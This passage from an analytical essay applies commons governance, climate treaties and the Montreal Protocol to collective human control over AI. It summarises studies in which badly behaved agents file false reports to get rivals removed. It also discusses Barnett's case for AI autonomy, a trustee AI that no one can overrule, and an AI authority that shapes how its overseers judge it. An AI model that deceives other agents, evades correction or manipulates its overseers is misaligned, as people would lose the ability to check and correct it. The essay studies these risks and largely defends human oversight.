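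Self-restraint also fails when some participants refuse to join in. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents told to respect a shared resource lose out to agents that are not. In *Restitution Over Deterrence*, one greedy outsider emptied a fishery within two or three rounds, and social pressure did not prevent this. Results were 2.7 to 4.3 times better when a majority could vote to return the outsider's catch to the lake immediately. Expelling the outsider worked less well.

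Penalties can also be misused against competitors. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) mixed equal numbers of well-behaved and badly behaved agents in three simulated settings, where any agent could get another removed by reporting it. In two of the settings, good agents were removed nearly as fast as bad ones, because the bad ones filed false reports against their competitors. Another system tracked each agent's reliability and increased the penalty for repeated false reports. It removed half as many good agents for the same share of bad ones. This is some support for Ostrom's graduated penalties, applied here to accusers as well.

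An agent that remembers nothing between sessions can't learn from a penalty, so *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for running a shared knowledge base, uses penalties for such agents to limit damage and alert their operators. If AI obeys its principal, the principal is the one to deter, even when the AI can remember penalties.

AI agents increasingly share computing power, databases and code, and could overuse them much as fishers overuse a lake. To make research on such problems more systematic, Truong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, propose testing models together with the rules around them, while varying the resource, the mix of agents, the method of enforcement and the ways a group can repair its cooperation after a failure. They also argue that sanctions should be understandable, legitimate,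 proportionate and reversible. Their position paper reports no experiment, but *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) reports a small one of this kind. In 960 runs, four agents requested shares of a common resource under a cap. Telling them the size of the cap changed how much they requested, even though the cap stayed the same.

These experiments, like the earlier ones on groups of agents, do not test whether people could change what a group does. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) argues that people should keep authority over the goals, priorities and acceptable risks of such groups.

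### Few users who stay and depend on the resource

The groups Ostrom studied were mostly small and stable, and their members could watch one another and depended on the resource they shared. The political scientists Singleton and Taylor argued that the communities that succeeded did so because their members were vulnerable to one another.

Users of AI often lack these advantages. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) describes Moltbook, a social network with more than 770,000 registered AI agents, about 12 per cent of them active. Individuals and organizations deployed the agents independently, on many kinds of hardware and without a central operator. A Taos farmer can see a neighbour open a ditch, but the owner of one of these agents may not even know which country the other owners live in. Ruan looked for 64 institutional functions in the agents' wider system and found at most 19 per cent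 of them. The list comes from one sociological theory, so a different theory might give a different figure.

Falling dependence on the resource may be a more serious problem. Suppose a hospital can save 3 units, once, by breaking the agreement to keep training radiologists. The other hospitals then stop cooperating with it, which costs it 1 unit in every later year that it still needs radiologists. If there is a 90 per cent chance each year that it will go on needing them, its expected loss is

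0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9

This expected loss is more than 3, so the hospital should keep the agreement. If the chance is only 70 per cent, the expected loss falls to about 2.3 and the hospital does better by breaking the agreement. At 75 per cent, the two choices are equally good. A firm that might move abroad can make the same calculation, using the chance that it will stay.

Field studies also support this. Cox and colleagues cite research showing that irrigation communities in south India cooperated less where they had closer ties to towns and markets. In Papua New Guinea, communities near markets had probably overfished the most valuable reef species.

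Some groups of AI users resemble Ostrom's communities more closely. Forty hospitals, for example, are few enough to know one another, they rarely move, and licensing creates a record of who may practise. Better AI could also make the hospitals easier to monitor. But monitoring cannot keep a hospital dependent on its radiologists once AI is reliable, even if society still needs them.

### Governing from many centres

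One response to the problem of scale is polycentric governance. Many centres make decisions at different levels, partly independently, while taking account of one another. A country with 1,000 hospitals could divide them into 25 regional groups of 40. Each hospital would have to monitor only 39 others instead of 999, and the 25 groups could monitor one another. Regions could try different rules and copy the ones that worked.

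The case for governing at several levels is that one level seldom fits the whole problem. *Multilevel Governance and Cross-Scale Coordination for Natural Resource Management*, in The Wealth of the Commons, argues that policy often goes wrong when institutions do not match the scale of a resource in space or time. For example, officials who face frequent elections may neglect plans that take decades.

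The evidence is weaker for large systems than for villages. In their review, Cox and colleagues found the least support for the principle of having several layers of organization. They did not examine large systems that communities do not run themselves. They find it plausible that some principles, such as proportionality and cheap ways to settle disputes, also apply at higher levels. But they are unsure whether the principles work at every scale, and they cite a strong argument that communities probably cannot solve large environmental problems alone.

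Efforts to govern shared resources globally have had mixed results. The engineers who maintain the internet's protocols have succeeded, but their task is easier because a network that departs from the common standard mostly cuts itself off. Fishing on the high seas is harder to govern. Regional organizations set catch limits, yet many stocks remain overfished, partly because a ship can register in a country that hasn't joined the organization. AI developers may likewise be able to avoid rules by operating from a country that hasn't agreed to them.

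Having many centres also protects less if they all rely on the same few AI suppliers and so share the same errors. A single release of a dangerous model can't be left to regional experiments either. Polycentric governance therefore seems better suited to losses that build up place by place, such as the loss of a profession's skills. If 24 regions let their radiologists disappear but one keeps its own, that region can still train people for the rest.

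## Climate change as a precedent

Greenhouse gases warm the whole planet wherever people emit them. One region can keep radiologists for the rest of a country, but no region can keep its atmosphere separate from everyone else's emissions. Climate change is therefore the closest thing to a full-scale test of what happens when billions of people control their own machines and share the combined result.

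For decades, people, firms and states have each controlled their own engines and power plants. Drivers could stop their cars and power companies could close their plants whenever they chose. Together, these machines still changed the climate, although governments knew this was happening and most said they did not want it.

In 1992 governments signed the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, which aims to prevent dangerous human interference with the climate. That year, people emitted about 22.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO2) from fossil fuels, and the air contained about 356 parts of CO2 per million. The figures for 2026 are 38.2 billion tonnes and 427.7 parts per million, according to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026). Since 1992, annual fossil emissions have risen by about 70 per cent, and almost half of the rise in CO2 concentration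 since pre-industrial times has occurred.

Total CO2 emissions in 2026 are expected to be the highest of any year, according to *Humanity on track to emit more CO2 in 2026 than ever before* (Katz-Rosene, 2026). Fossil emissions fell by 0.4 per cent, partly because the conflict with Iran reduced oil use, but emissions from forests and peatland rose by more.

In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments set the more precise goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) concluded that the world will pass 1.5°C. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that even on the best remaining path, warming would peak at about 1.7 to 1.8°C. That path requires countries to cut emissions by 45 per cent between 2025 and 2035, but their current pledges would cut them by only 11 to 15 per cent. Under current policies, the world will be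 about 2.8°C warmer by 2100, or 2.6°C if countries keep their pledges, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026).

### A perfect moral storm

In *A Perfect Moral Storm*, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) argues that people find it so hard to act on climate change because of three sets of difficulties that make one another worse.

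Countries are in the same position as the 100 firms that delegate to AI, and no world authority can punish those that pollute. Fossil fuels also support whole economies, so people whose money and power depend on them resist change. The richest countries have emitted the most, and the poorest, which are likely to suffer the most, have little power to hold them to account.

The climate treaties have not overcome these difficulties. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for rich countries only, and the United States never ratified it. Under the Paris Agreement, each country chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it or for leaving the agreement. The United States left in January 2026. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) calculated that the withdrawal would cancel about 0.1°C of the improvement in projected warming.

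Gardiner considers the difficulties between generations even more serious. Suppose each generation gains 3 by burning fossil fuels freely and loses 5 if the previous generation did so. If every generation burns them, the first ends up with 3 and each later one with 3 − 5 = −2. If none does, each ends up with 0. Every later generation would therefore prefer that nobody burned them, but each still gains 3 by burning them, whatever its predecessors did. It can't make a deal with people who are dead or not yet born, and the first generation wouldn't want a deal anyway, because it only gains from burning.

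Real generations overlap, and parents care about their children, but Gardiner doubts that this solves the problem. He also cites an estimate by the climate scientist David Archer that 17 to 33 per cent of the carbon from fossil fuels will still be in the air after a thousand years. Much of the damage comes long after the emissions, so by the time people notice it, their emissions are already bound to cause more.

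The remaining difficulties are theoretical. Moral theories deal poorly with scientific uncertainty and with people who do not exist yet. Gardiner worries most that the problem's complexity is convenient for people now alive, who can negotiate weak agreements, celebrate them as great achievements, and keep passing the harm on to future generations.

AI offers similar temptations. A government could require a person to approve every automated decision, then declare that humans are in control even if the reviewers had no time to read what they approved. But the conflict between generations may be milder than with climate change. If AI replaces most human work within twenty years, many of the people who delegated to it will live with the consequences.

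### Whether one person's emissions matter

Each person's share of the problem is so small that some philosophers doubt it does any harm. In *It's Not My Fault* (2005), Walter Sinnott-Armstrong imagines driving a gas-guzzling car just for fun. He argues that climate change would be just as bad if he stayed at home, and that no defensible moral principle obliges individuals to cut their emissions. He would rather they pressed governments to act. *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?* (Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2018) defends a similar view against several objections.

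Vance (2025) discusses a related puzzle in which many people each turn a dial connected to a torture victim. No single turn makes a difference the victim can feel, but all the turns together cause agony. Vance argues that a single turn cannot cause a tiny part of the harm, because an increase in pain that nobody can feel seems contradictory. If emissions work the same way, only the total causes harm.

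Broome (2019), in *Against Denialism*, replies that each person's emissions may do harm and certainly do expected harm, which is the probability-weighted average of the possible harms. Suppose one drive in every million triggers a flood that does $5 million of damage, while the others do none. A driver who can't know which drive will trigger the flood does $5 of expected damage per drive. In Broome's own account, the atmosphere is so unstable that a single drive will change where typhoons form decades later. That change could be good or bad, but on average extra CO2 makes things worse.

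Bakshi (2023), in *Against Broome’s “Against Denialism”*, objects that this argument would also condemn breathing, since everyone exhales CO2 and could occasionally skip a breath. He adds that staying at home changes the future weather too. Neither objection seems strong. People exhale carbon that plants recently took from the air, so breathing adds almost nothing to the total. Bakshi thinks Broome can't use this reply, but expected harm surely depends on how much carbon an act adds. And staying at home changes the weather without adding the exhaust.

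Broome seems to be right about harm, but that doesn't give the driver control over the climate. She prevents $5 of expected damage by staying at home, but she can't solve the problem alone, just as a single driver in Braess's example couldn't.

Large emitters can't use the excuse that their share is negligible. China produces 32 per cent of the world's fossil emissions, so its decisions have a visible effect. The decisions of the few companies that train the most powerful AI models also have a visible effect, unlike those of a dentist who lets an AI manage her appointments.

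### The treaty that worked

States have controlled one kind of global pollutant much more successfully. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to restrict the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, mainly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans. They later tightened the limits and ended nearly all production.

The ozone layer has responded. The "hole" that forms over Antarctica each spring was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992 in 2025, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026). At its peak, the 2025 hole was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010. Weather affects the size of the hole in any one year, so the longer trend is better evidence. *世界气象组织：全球臭氧层恢复持续见效* (Wang, 2026), a report for the news agency Xinhua, quotes the head of the WMO as saying that the layer has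 been recovering since 2000 and should recover completely within decades.

Ozone depletion was an easier problem than climate change for several reasons. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the American firm DuPont alone made about a quarter. Substitutes were available or likely. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) argues that ending production was such a bargain that rich countries could afford to pay poorer ones not to build CFC industries. The likely victims of climate change are relatively poor and can't pay wealthy emitters to stop.

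The United States also had a selfish reason to restrict CFCs. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that doing so would have been worthwhile for the country even if it had acted alone. By contrast, he thought that even if the United States and China had eliminated all their greenhouse gas emissions, this would not have reduced the problem of climate change much, because so much gas had already accumulated. Daniel Magraw's reply, *The Worst of Times, or “It Wouldn’t Be Cool”*, questions how much such calculations explain. According to an editors' summary of the exchange, he thinks that Sunstein plays down the differences between the two problems, and that governments may have motives besides costs and benefits.

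Much of the protocol's enforcement came from trade rules. Members had to stop trading CFCs with non-members, and later stopped importing some products containing CFCs from them. Each new member therefore made staying out more costly. In the game with 100 firms, by contrast, a firm that doesn't hold back gains most when nearly all the others do.

In 2016 the members extended the protocol to hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs. These chemicals do not damage ozone, but some trap thousands of times as much heat per tonne as CO2. The same treaty now limits some of the emissions that cause climate change, which suggests that cooperation depended more on who made the pollutant and what could replace it than on whether the problem was ozone or climate.

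### Which case AI resembles

| Feature | Ozone | Climate | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | A few chemical producers | Billions of users of fossil fuels | A few leading developers, but millions of firms and people who delegate |
| Substitutes | Available or likely by the late 1980s | Expensive in 1992, often cheap now | Using AI while keeping people able to take over, at extra cost |
| Gain from acting alone | Large enough for the United States | Small for most countries | Large in some domestic services, perhaps negative in military or export industries |
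| Who is harmed | People in rich countries as well as poor ones | Mostly poorer countries and later generations | Probably workers everywhere, including those in the countries that build AI |
| Enforcement | Limits on trade with outsiders | Mostly voluntary pledges | No comparable treaty, though few companies make advanced chips |
| Measurement | Direct | Direct | No agreed measure of human influence |

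AI looks most like the ozone case if the aim is to control its development. A handful of companies train the strongest models, and they need chips that few factories can make. Governments could withhold chips from developers in countries that reject common rules, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade. But unlike a CFC producer, an AI developer could accidentally make its product permanently available to the world, since anyone can copy a model once its weights (the numbers that make it work) are public.

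Controlling how much people delegate to AI looks more like controlling climate change. Every hospital, ministry and household decides for itself how much to delegate, and gets most of the benefit of its decision. Restricting developers would reduce delegation only by limiting what AI can do, which would also deprive people of safer surgery and cheaper services.

The lack of a good substitute for delegating to AI may be the greatest obstacle. A refrigerator keeps food just as cold without CFCs, and a lamp doesn't need electricity from coal. But a firm delegates to AI largely because it wants to stop paying people to do the work. A hospital can let AI read its scans and still pay radiologists to practise, but it loses part of the saving. Solar panels also became cheaper as factories made more of them, whereas training a radiologist takes about as long however many have already been trained.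 Better teaching could help somewhat. Otherwise, people may have to pay indefinitely to preserve their ability to take over from AI.

AI is a more encouraging case in that many of the people at risk can vote in the countries that build it. American wage earners can press their own government in a way that farmers in Bangladesh could never press American power companies. A country that keeps its hospitals able to run without AI also gets much of the benefit itself. But it has less reason to act alone when AI controls drones or designs goods for export, because a rival that delegates more to AI may win the war or take its customers.

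### Whether climate change was a loss of control

Humanity set the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C and is now missing it. Strictly speaking, this is not a loss of control, because humanity never controlled the climate. Humanity may instead have been gaining control of its emissions, very slowly.

When governments signed the Paris Agreement, the world was heading for around 4°C of warming, compared with about 2.8°C under current policies, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The Global Carbon Project reports that total CO2 emissions grew by 1.7 per cent a year in the decade before last and by 0.3 per cent a year in the last one. If they had kept growing at the earlier rate, they would now be about 15 per cent higher. Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now meet two thirds of the growth in energy demand. UNEP reports, in a summary reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions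 Gap Report* (2026), that solar and wind have repeatedly outpaced even the most optimistic forecasts and that climate policies have measurably reduced emissions.

Supporters of this reading can argue that people changed what was profitable instead of persuading every driver to stay at home. Governments subsidized solar panels when they were expensive, manufacturers learned to make them cheaply, and then even people who didn't care about the climate bought them. The collective decision to subsidize panels could therefore work through individual self-interest.

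The fall in projected warming overstates how much control people had, though. When UNEP lowered its projection from 3.1 to 2.8°C in 2025, a third of the change came from new methods of calculation. Luck with technology may also explain some of the fall since Paris. The 2026 dip in fossil emissions is a particularly poor example of control, since it was an unintended effect of the fighting over Iran. To credit people's wishes for the fall, we would have to show that emissions would have been higher if fewer people had cared about the climate. The evidence that policies reduce emissions supports this for part of the fall, but it doesn't establish how large that part is.

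Voters have often resisted fuel taxes, but this is weak evidence that they valued cheap energy more than a stable climate and so got the outcome they wanted. A country that taxes its own fuel pays the whole cost and receives only a fraction of the benefit, so its voters might reject the tax and still welcome a deal in which every country paid.

The record fits weak and delayed control better than full control or none. People seem to have made 4°C of warming much less likely, but they acted too late to prevent 1.5°C. UNEP still describes a path with about a 50 per cent chance of returning warming to 1.5°C by 2100. That path depends partly on removing CO2 from the air. Apart from conventional methods such as planting forests, all removal methods together now remove less CO2 in a year than fossil fuels emit in 30 minutes.

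### Where the precedent may mislead

People debating climate policy could refer to temperature records. Everyone could see whether CO2 was rising, and scientists could estimate how much each country had added. A society that is losing influence to AI has no comparable measurements, so it might not notice the problem until much later, or might panic about a problem it did not have. Even good monitoring has to be maintained. *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (Arete News, 2026) reports a WMO warning that the world is losing its ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery.

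A more important difference is that burning coal did not make governments or firms less dependent on people. Citizens could therefore act late and still have influence through their votes and their work. If AI replaces most of that work, a society that waits thirty years to correct its course may have much less power to do so. The slow control that seems to be working on emissions could then fail for AI, even if people cared just as much.

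AI might also help people respond to shared problems much faster. Climate negotiators have spent decades estimating damage, checking one another's figures and searching for terms that nearly 200 governments would accept. Capable AI could do much of this in days, and could also help design cheaper substitutes. Unlike coal, AI could therefore help people negotiate limits on its own use. But disputes over who should pay have often held up climate agreements, and faster calculations don't make anyone more willing to pay.

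## Whether collective control is worth having

Humanity has needed decades of negotiation to gain weak control over its emissions, and controlling its use of AI could take as much. People who are already safe and prosperous might reasonably ask how that control would benefit them.

Matthew Barnett argues in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (2025) that humanity could lose most of its relative influence without disaster. In what he calls peaceful disempowerment, people's share of wealth, prestige and decision-making shrinks, but nobody steals their property, abolishes their rights or makes the planet uninhabitable.

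Barnett developed the argument further in a discussion of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, arguing that each of us is already helpless against the rest of the world, which could kill us or take everything we own. Few people worry about this, because the law protects them. Retired people live comfortably even though nobody needs their work. Duvenaud used the decline of the aristocracy as a warning, but Barnett points out that many aristocrats grew richer by investing in industry, since most of the new wealth did not come at their expense.

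Applied to collective control, the argument has four premises:

1. Someone much weaker than the rest of society can still be safe if the law protects her.
2. A group can lose relative influence while its members become better off.
3. The law would go on protecting people after most of them had lost their influence.
4. People have no strong reason to want influence except to stay safe and prosperous.

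The first two are true, although the second has exceptions. The Russian aristocracy lost nearly everything after 1917.

The third is much less certain. Kulveit and colleagues hold that institutions have served people because those institutions needed them. One person is weak against society, but the police officers, jurors and voters who uphold her rights want the same rights for themselves. Retired people can vote, and most workers have reason to protect them because they expect to retire too. If nearly everyone lost influence at once, the few who kept it might have no such reason to protect the rest.

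This reply isn't decisive, because laws also protect people whom no employer needs. An obedient AI would enforce those laws as faithfully for the weak as for the strong, but it would also enforce a law that repealed them. People's safety would therefore depend on who could change the law.

Barnett describes AIs that pursue their own goals and share power with people. One reader of his essay objected that the classes that overtook the aristocracy did so by earning wages. AIs, the reader argued, would probably earn little more than their running costs, and humans start with all the wealth. If every AI instead obeys, influence passes to the people and organizations that own the most AI. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also predicts that economic power will become concentrated among humans. For most people, accepting Barnett's third premise would then mean trusting those owners.

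### A trustee nobody can overrule

To test the fourth premise, suppose AI systems run the courts, hospitals and power grid as trustees for everyone. The systems treat people fairly, ask them what they want, and govern better than any government has. Everyone still directs a personal assistant, but no election, court or protest can overrule the trustees. This example drops the assumption that every AI stops when told, to see what people would be missing. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar outcome, in which people lose control but AI improves their welfare, and treats alignment as a failsafe for that case.

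Even people who cared only about safety and prosperity would have reason to want a way to overrule the trustee. They might need to correct its errors, stop it from withdrawing their protections, or delay an irreversible choice.

Suppose the trustee's rule is worth 10 to society if its values are right and −100 if they are subtly wrong, and there is a 10 per cent chance that they are wrong. If nobody can end its rule, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1. If people can end its rule and always do so when its values are wrong, the outcome in that case is worth −5 instead of −100, and the expected value rises to 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5.

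People might also dismiss a good trustee by mistake. With these figures, the power to dismiss it is worth having unless they would make that mistake more than about 70 per cent of the time. If the chance that the trustee has the wrong values is only 1 per cent, the limit falls to about 6 per cent. The instrumental case for control therefore weakens as the trustee becomes more reliable, and disappears if the trustee is perfect.

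People governed by an authority would need some way to know how reliable it was. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers an authority that tries to do its job but is far more capable than its overseers. On one theory of legitimacy, people don't have to understand an authority's reasoning as long as they can judge its record. Rost argues that an authority this capable could influence the measures people used to judge it, and could change the world so much that nobody could tell how things would have gone without it.

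Ordinary institutions are subject to several separate checks. A central bank may explain itself badly, but politicians can still question its officials and replace them. In Rost's case these checks fail together, because they all depend on people's ability to evaluate the authority independently. A legal right to dismiss the trustee would also be useless if people could not use it in practice.

### Three ways to lose power

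Now suppose the trustee is perfect and everyone knows it. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes three losses of power, which help describe what people would still lack. Domination is someone having illegitimate power over you, incapacitation is losing your ability to build a flourishing life, and disenfranchisement is humanity losing its influence over the shape of civilization.

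Disenfranchisement and incapacitation can occur separately. In one of Bales's scenarios, people keep most of Earth's resources and a flourishing society, while AI systems build a civilization across the rest of the Milky Way. Nobody is incapacitated, but humanity has no say in most of what happens. People under the trustee are also disenfranchised but not incapacitated.

It is harder to say whether the trustee dominates them. Bales borrows an example from the philosopher Amy Allen, in which a basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where. The coach has power over the players but does not dominate them, because they consent and the coach uses the power for their good. The trustee also acts for people's good, but people cannot leave the trustee the way a player can leave a team.

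*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) argues that even a kind AI would dominate people. It discusses a remark by the computer scientist Marvin Minsky about machines that had taken control: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." For Pettit, one agent dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices without having to respect the other's interests as the other sees them, even if it never interferes. *Digital Domination* (2025) quotes Pettit's comparison with a building, where open doors are not enough for freedom if a doorkeeper could easily close them.

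Sparrow does not think consulting people would help much, because the final check on any government is that its citizens can overthrow it. People who knew they lived at the AI's discretion would have reason to flatter it, and would find it hard to make plans because the AI might disrupt them.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that the same reasoning would require us to hope there is no God, since nobody could overthrow a perfectly good God either. He also imagines a humanity corrupted by luxury that decides to attack every alien civilization that might become a threat. A friendly AI that could stop the attack would dominate humanity, but the future would be better with the AI than without it. Luck concludes that we should want as much freedom as we can have while someone is still able to interfere for the right reasons. He compares this to parents, who need some power over their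 children to raise them well.

Luck shows that other things can matter more than freedom from domination, but not that losing it is harmless. A parent's power over a child ends when the child grows up, but the trustee's power never ends. People can choose whether to build the trustee, but not whether God exists. Luck himself isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to hold such power.

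The other non-instrumental reason is authorship. People may want to help decide what their society becomes, even if someone else would decide better. Residents of a town might prefer a park they planned to a nicer one planned without them. Rost cites a similar idea from the theory of federal government, that communities have reason to govern themselves even where a higher authority would get better results.

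Helping to decide humanity's future has real value, but probably only modest value for each person. With eight billion people deciding, hardly anyone would notice their own contribution, so the value must come mostly from belonging to a group that decides. It would be hard to justify collective control on that ground if it led to many deaths from worse medicine.

Barnett would also ask why only humans should have control. He compares alignment to engineering a child who exists only to serve its parents, which most people would find horrifying. If AIs have preferences that matter morally, he thinks people should not deny them freedom merely because they aren't biological. According to Bales, once AIs with moral status existed in large numbers, it might be just for them to have most of the influence, but that doesn't mean people should want this outcome while they are still deciding whether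 to create such AIs.

### The dangers of a body that can steer humanity

The trustee discussed so far has been an AI, but a human organization powerful enough to steer humanity could also be impossible to resist. It might govern badly through ignorance, or a small group might capture it and use it against everyone else.

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, explained why a central board is likely to be ignorant. Much of what an economy needs to know is about particular times and places, such as which cargo ship is about to sail half empty. People on the spot know this, but statistics leave it out, so a central board can't use it. Prices can pass on what matters. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and thousands of manufacturers use less, although few of them know why.

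AI could weaken this objection. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, model a headquarters and two local managers. As long as only the managers can hold local knowledge, the business does better if they own the equipment that depends on it. AI can record much of this knowledge and send it to headquarters. Central ownership is then certain to do better if

λ > 1 + 3α

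Here λ is the factor by which joint direction multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and α is the fraction of that effort's value that the manager could achieve without headquarters. If α is 0.2, central ownership is better whenever joint direction makes the effort more than 1.6 times as valuable.

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb replies that knowledge can also flow the other way. A restaurant owner with good AI could forecast demand as well as a chain's head office does, and so might not need the chain. Hayek's argument also still counts against a body that tries to direct everything, because no headquarters can record wishes that people form only at the moment of choosing. Even if AI made central direction efficient, it could still be unsafe. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that centralized economic power can lead to centralized political power.

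The economist Bryan Caplan fears that such power could become permanent. Writing on Econlib (2008), he gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He admits that this involves guesswork. He also warns that people who want world government to protect against catastrophe could bring about this greater danger.

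The worst regimes of the last century did not stay at their worst for long. Caplan noted on Econlib (2005) that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its people after Stalin died, and China became freer after Mao died. A world government would have no freer neighbours to compete with, and if AI ran it on fixed instructions, it might not change when its leader died.

The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that nobody could escape a bad world government by moving abroad. Even a well-meaning one could make its errors permanent, because there would be no other country where people could see a different policy working.

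*Stable totalitarianism* ranks the risk of a lasting totalitarian regime somewhat below the most pressing problems, because such a regime would have to take several unlikely steps. The first is to dominate much of the world, by conquest or by taking over a great power or a world government. This is only partly reassuring, because a body built to steer humanity would make that step easier.

Having no such body also has dangers. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's view that surveillance and global governance could protect civilization if technology enabled a single malicious person to start a pandemic that killed billions. Bostrom thinks the case for these measures is about as strong as the probability that such technology will appear, and he accepts that they carry grave dangers.

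Any such body would also reduce individual control. If it banned powerful biological models, a researcher with a perfectly obedient AI could no longer use that AI to look for a vaccine. People who want collective control to avoid living at someone else's discretion could end up subject to whoever ran the body.

### Steering and stopping

A body can avoid some of these dangers if it only has the power to halt developments or restore earlier arrangements. Using that power leaves people otherwise alone, whereas steering requires them to choose a destination and direct one another towards it. Krier's limited state, which forbids some actions and lets people bargain over the rest, is closer to the narrower power than to steering.

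| Reason to want collective control | Would the power to stop or reverse be enough? |
|---|---|
| Correcting errors | Usually, if people can still restore what they had before |
| Keeping protections in force | Yes, if people can block changes to them |
| Avoiding irreversible choices | Yes, if people can act in time |
| Not living at another's discretion | Partly, though people would also want a say in any body that can coerce them |
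| Authorship of a shared future | No |

The instrumental reasons therefore mostly support only the narrower power to stop things. Stopping can also secure much of the gain from acting together. The drivers in Braess's example could close the new link and recover all the time they had lost to it, and steering the ideal number of them across it each day would save only seconds more. But a society can't pay for inspectors or research by stopping things, so public goods still require some steering.

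Hayek's objection is much weaker against this narrower power, because people can ban something without knowing how everyone should live without it. For example, governments phased out CFCs and left manufacturers to work out how to build refrigerators without them.

Caplan's fear still applies, because anyone who can switch off every dangerous AI can also switch off the opposition's AI, and would probably need to inspect computers everywhere. Rost describes how this power could also grow. Legislatures might give a successful authority one new task after another, each by a proper vote, or let it exceed its powers in a crisis and approve this afterwards. People could guard against this by making every order to halt expire after a year unless renewed, and by letting each country decide about dangers that don't cross its borders.

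Stopping the use of AI can also do harm. A body that halted surgical AI for five years would be responsible for the patients the AI could have saved. Some reversals are possible only if people have prepared for them. A country can go back to human radiologists only if someone decided years earlier to keep training them.
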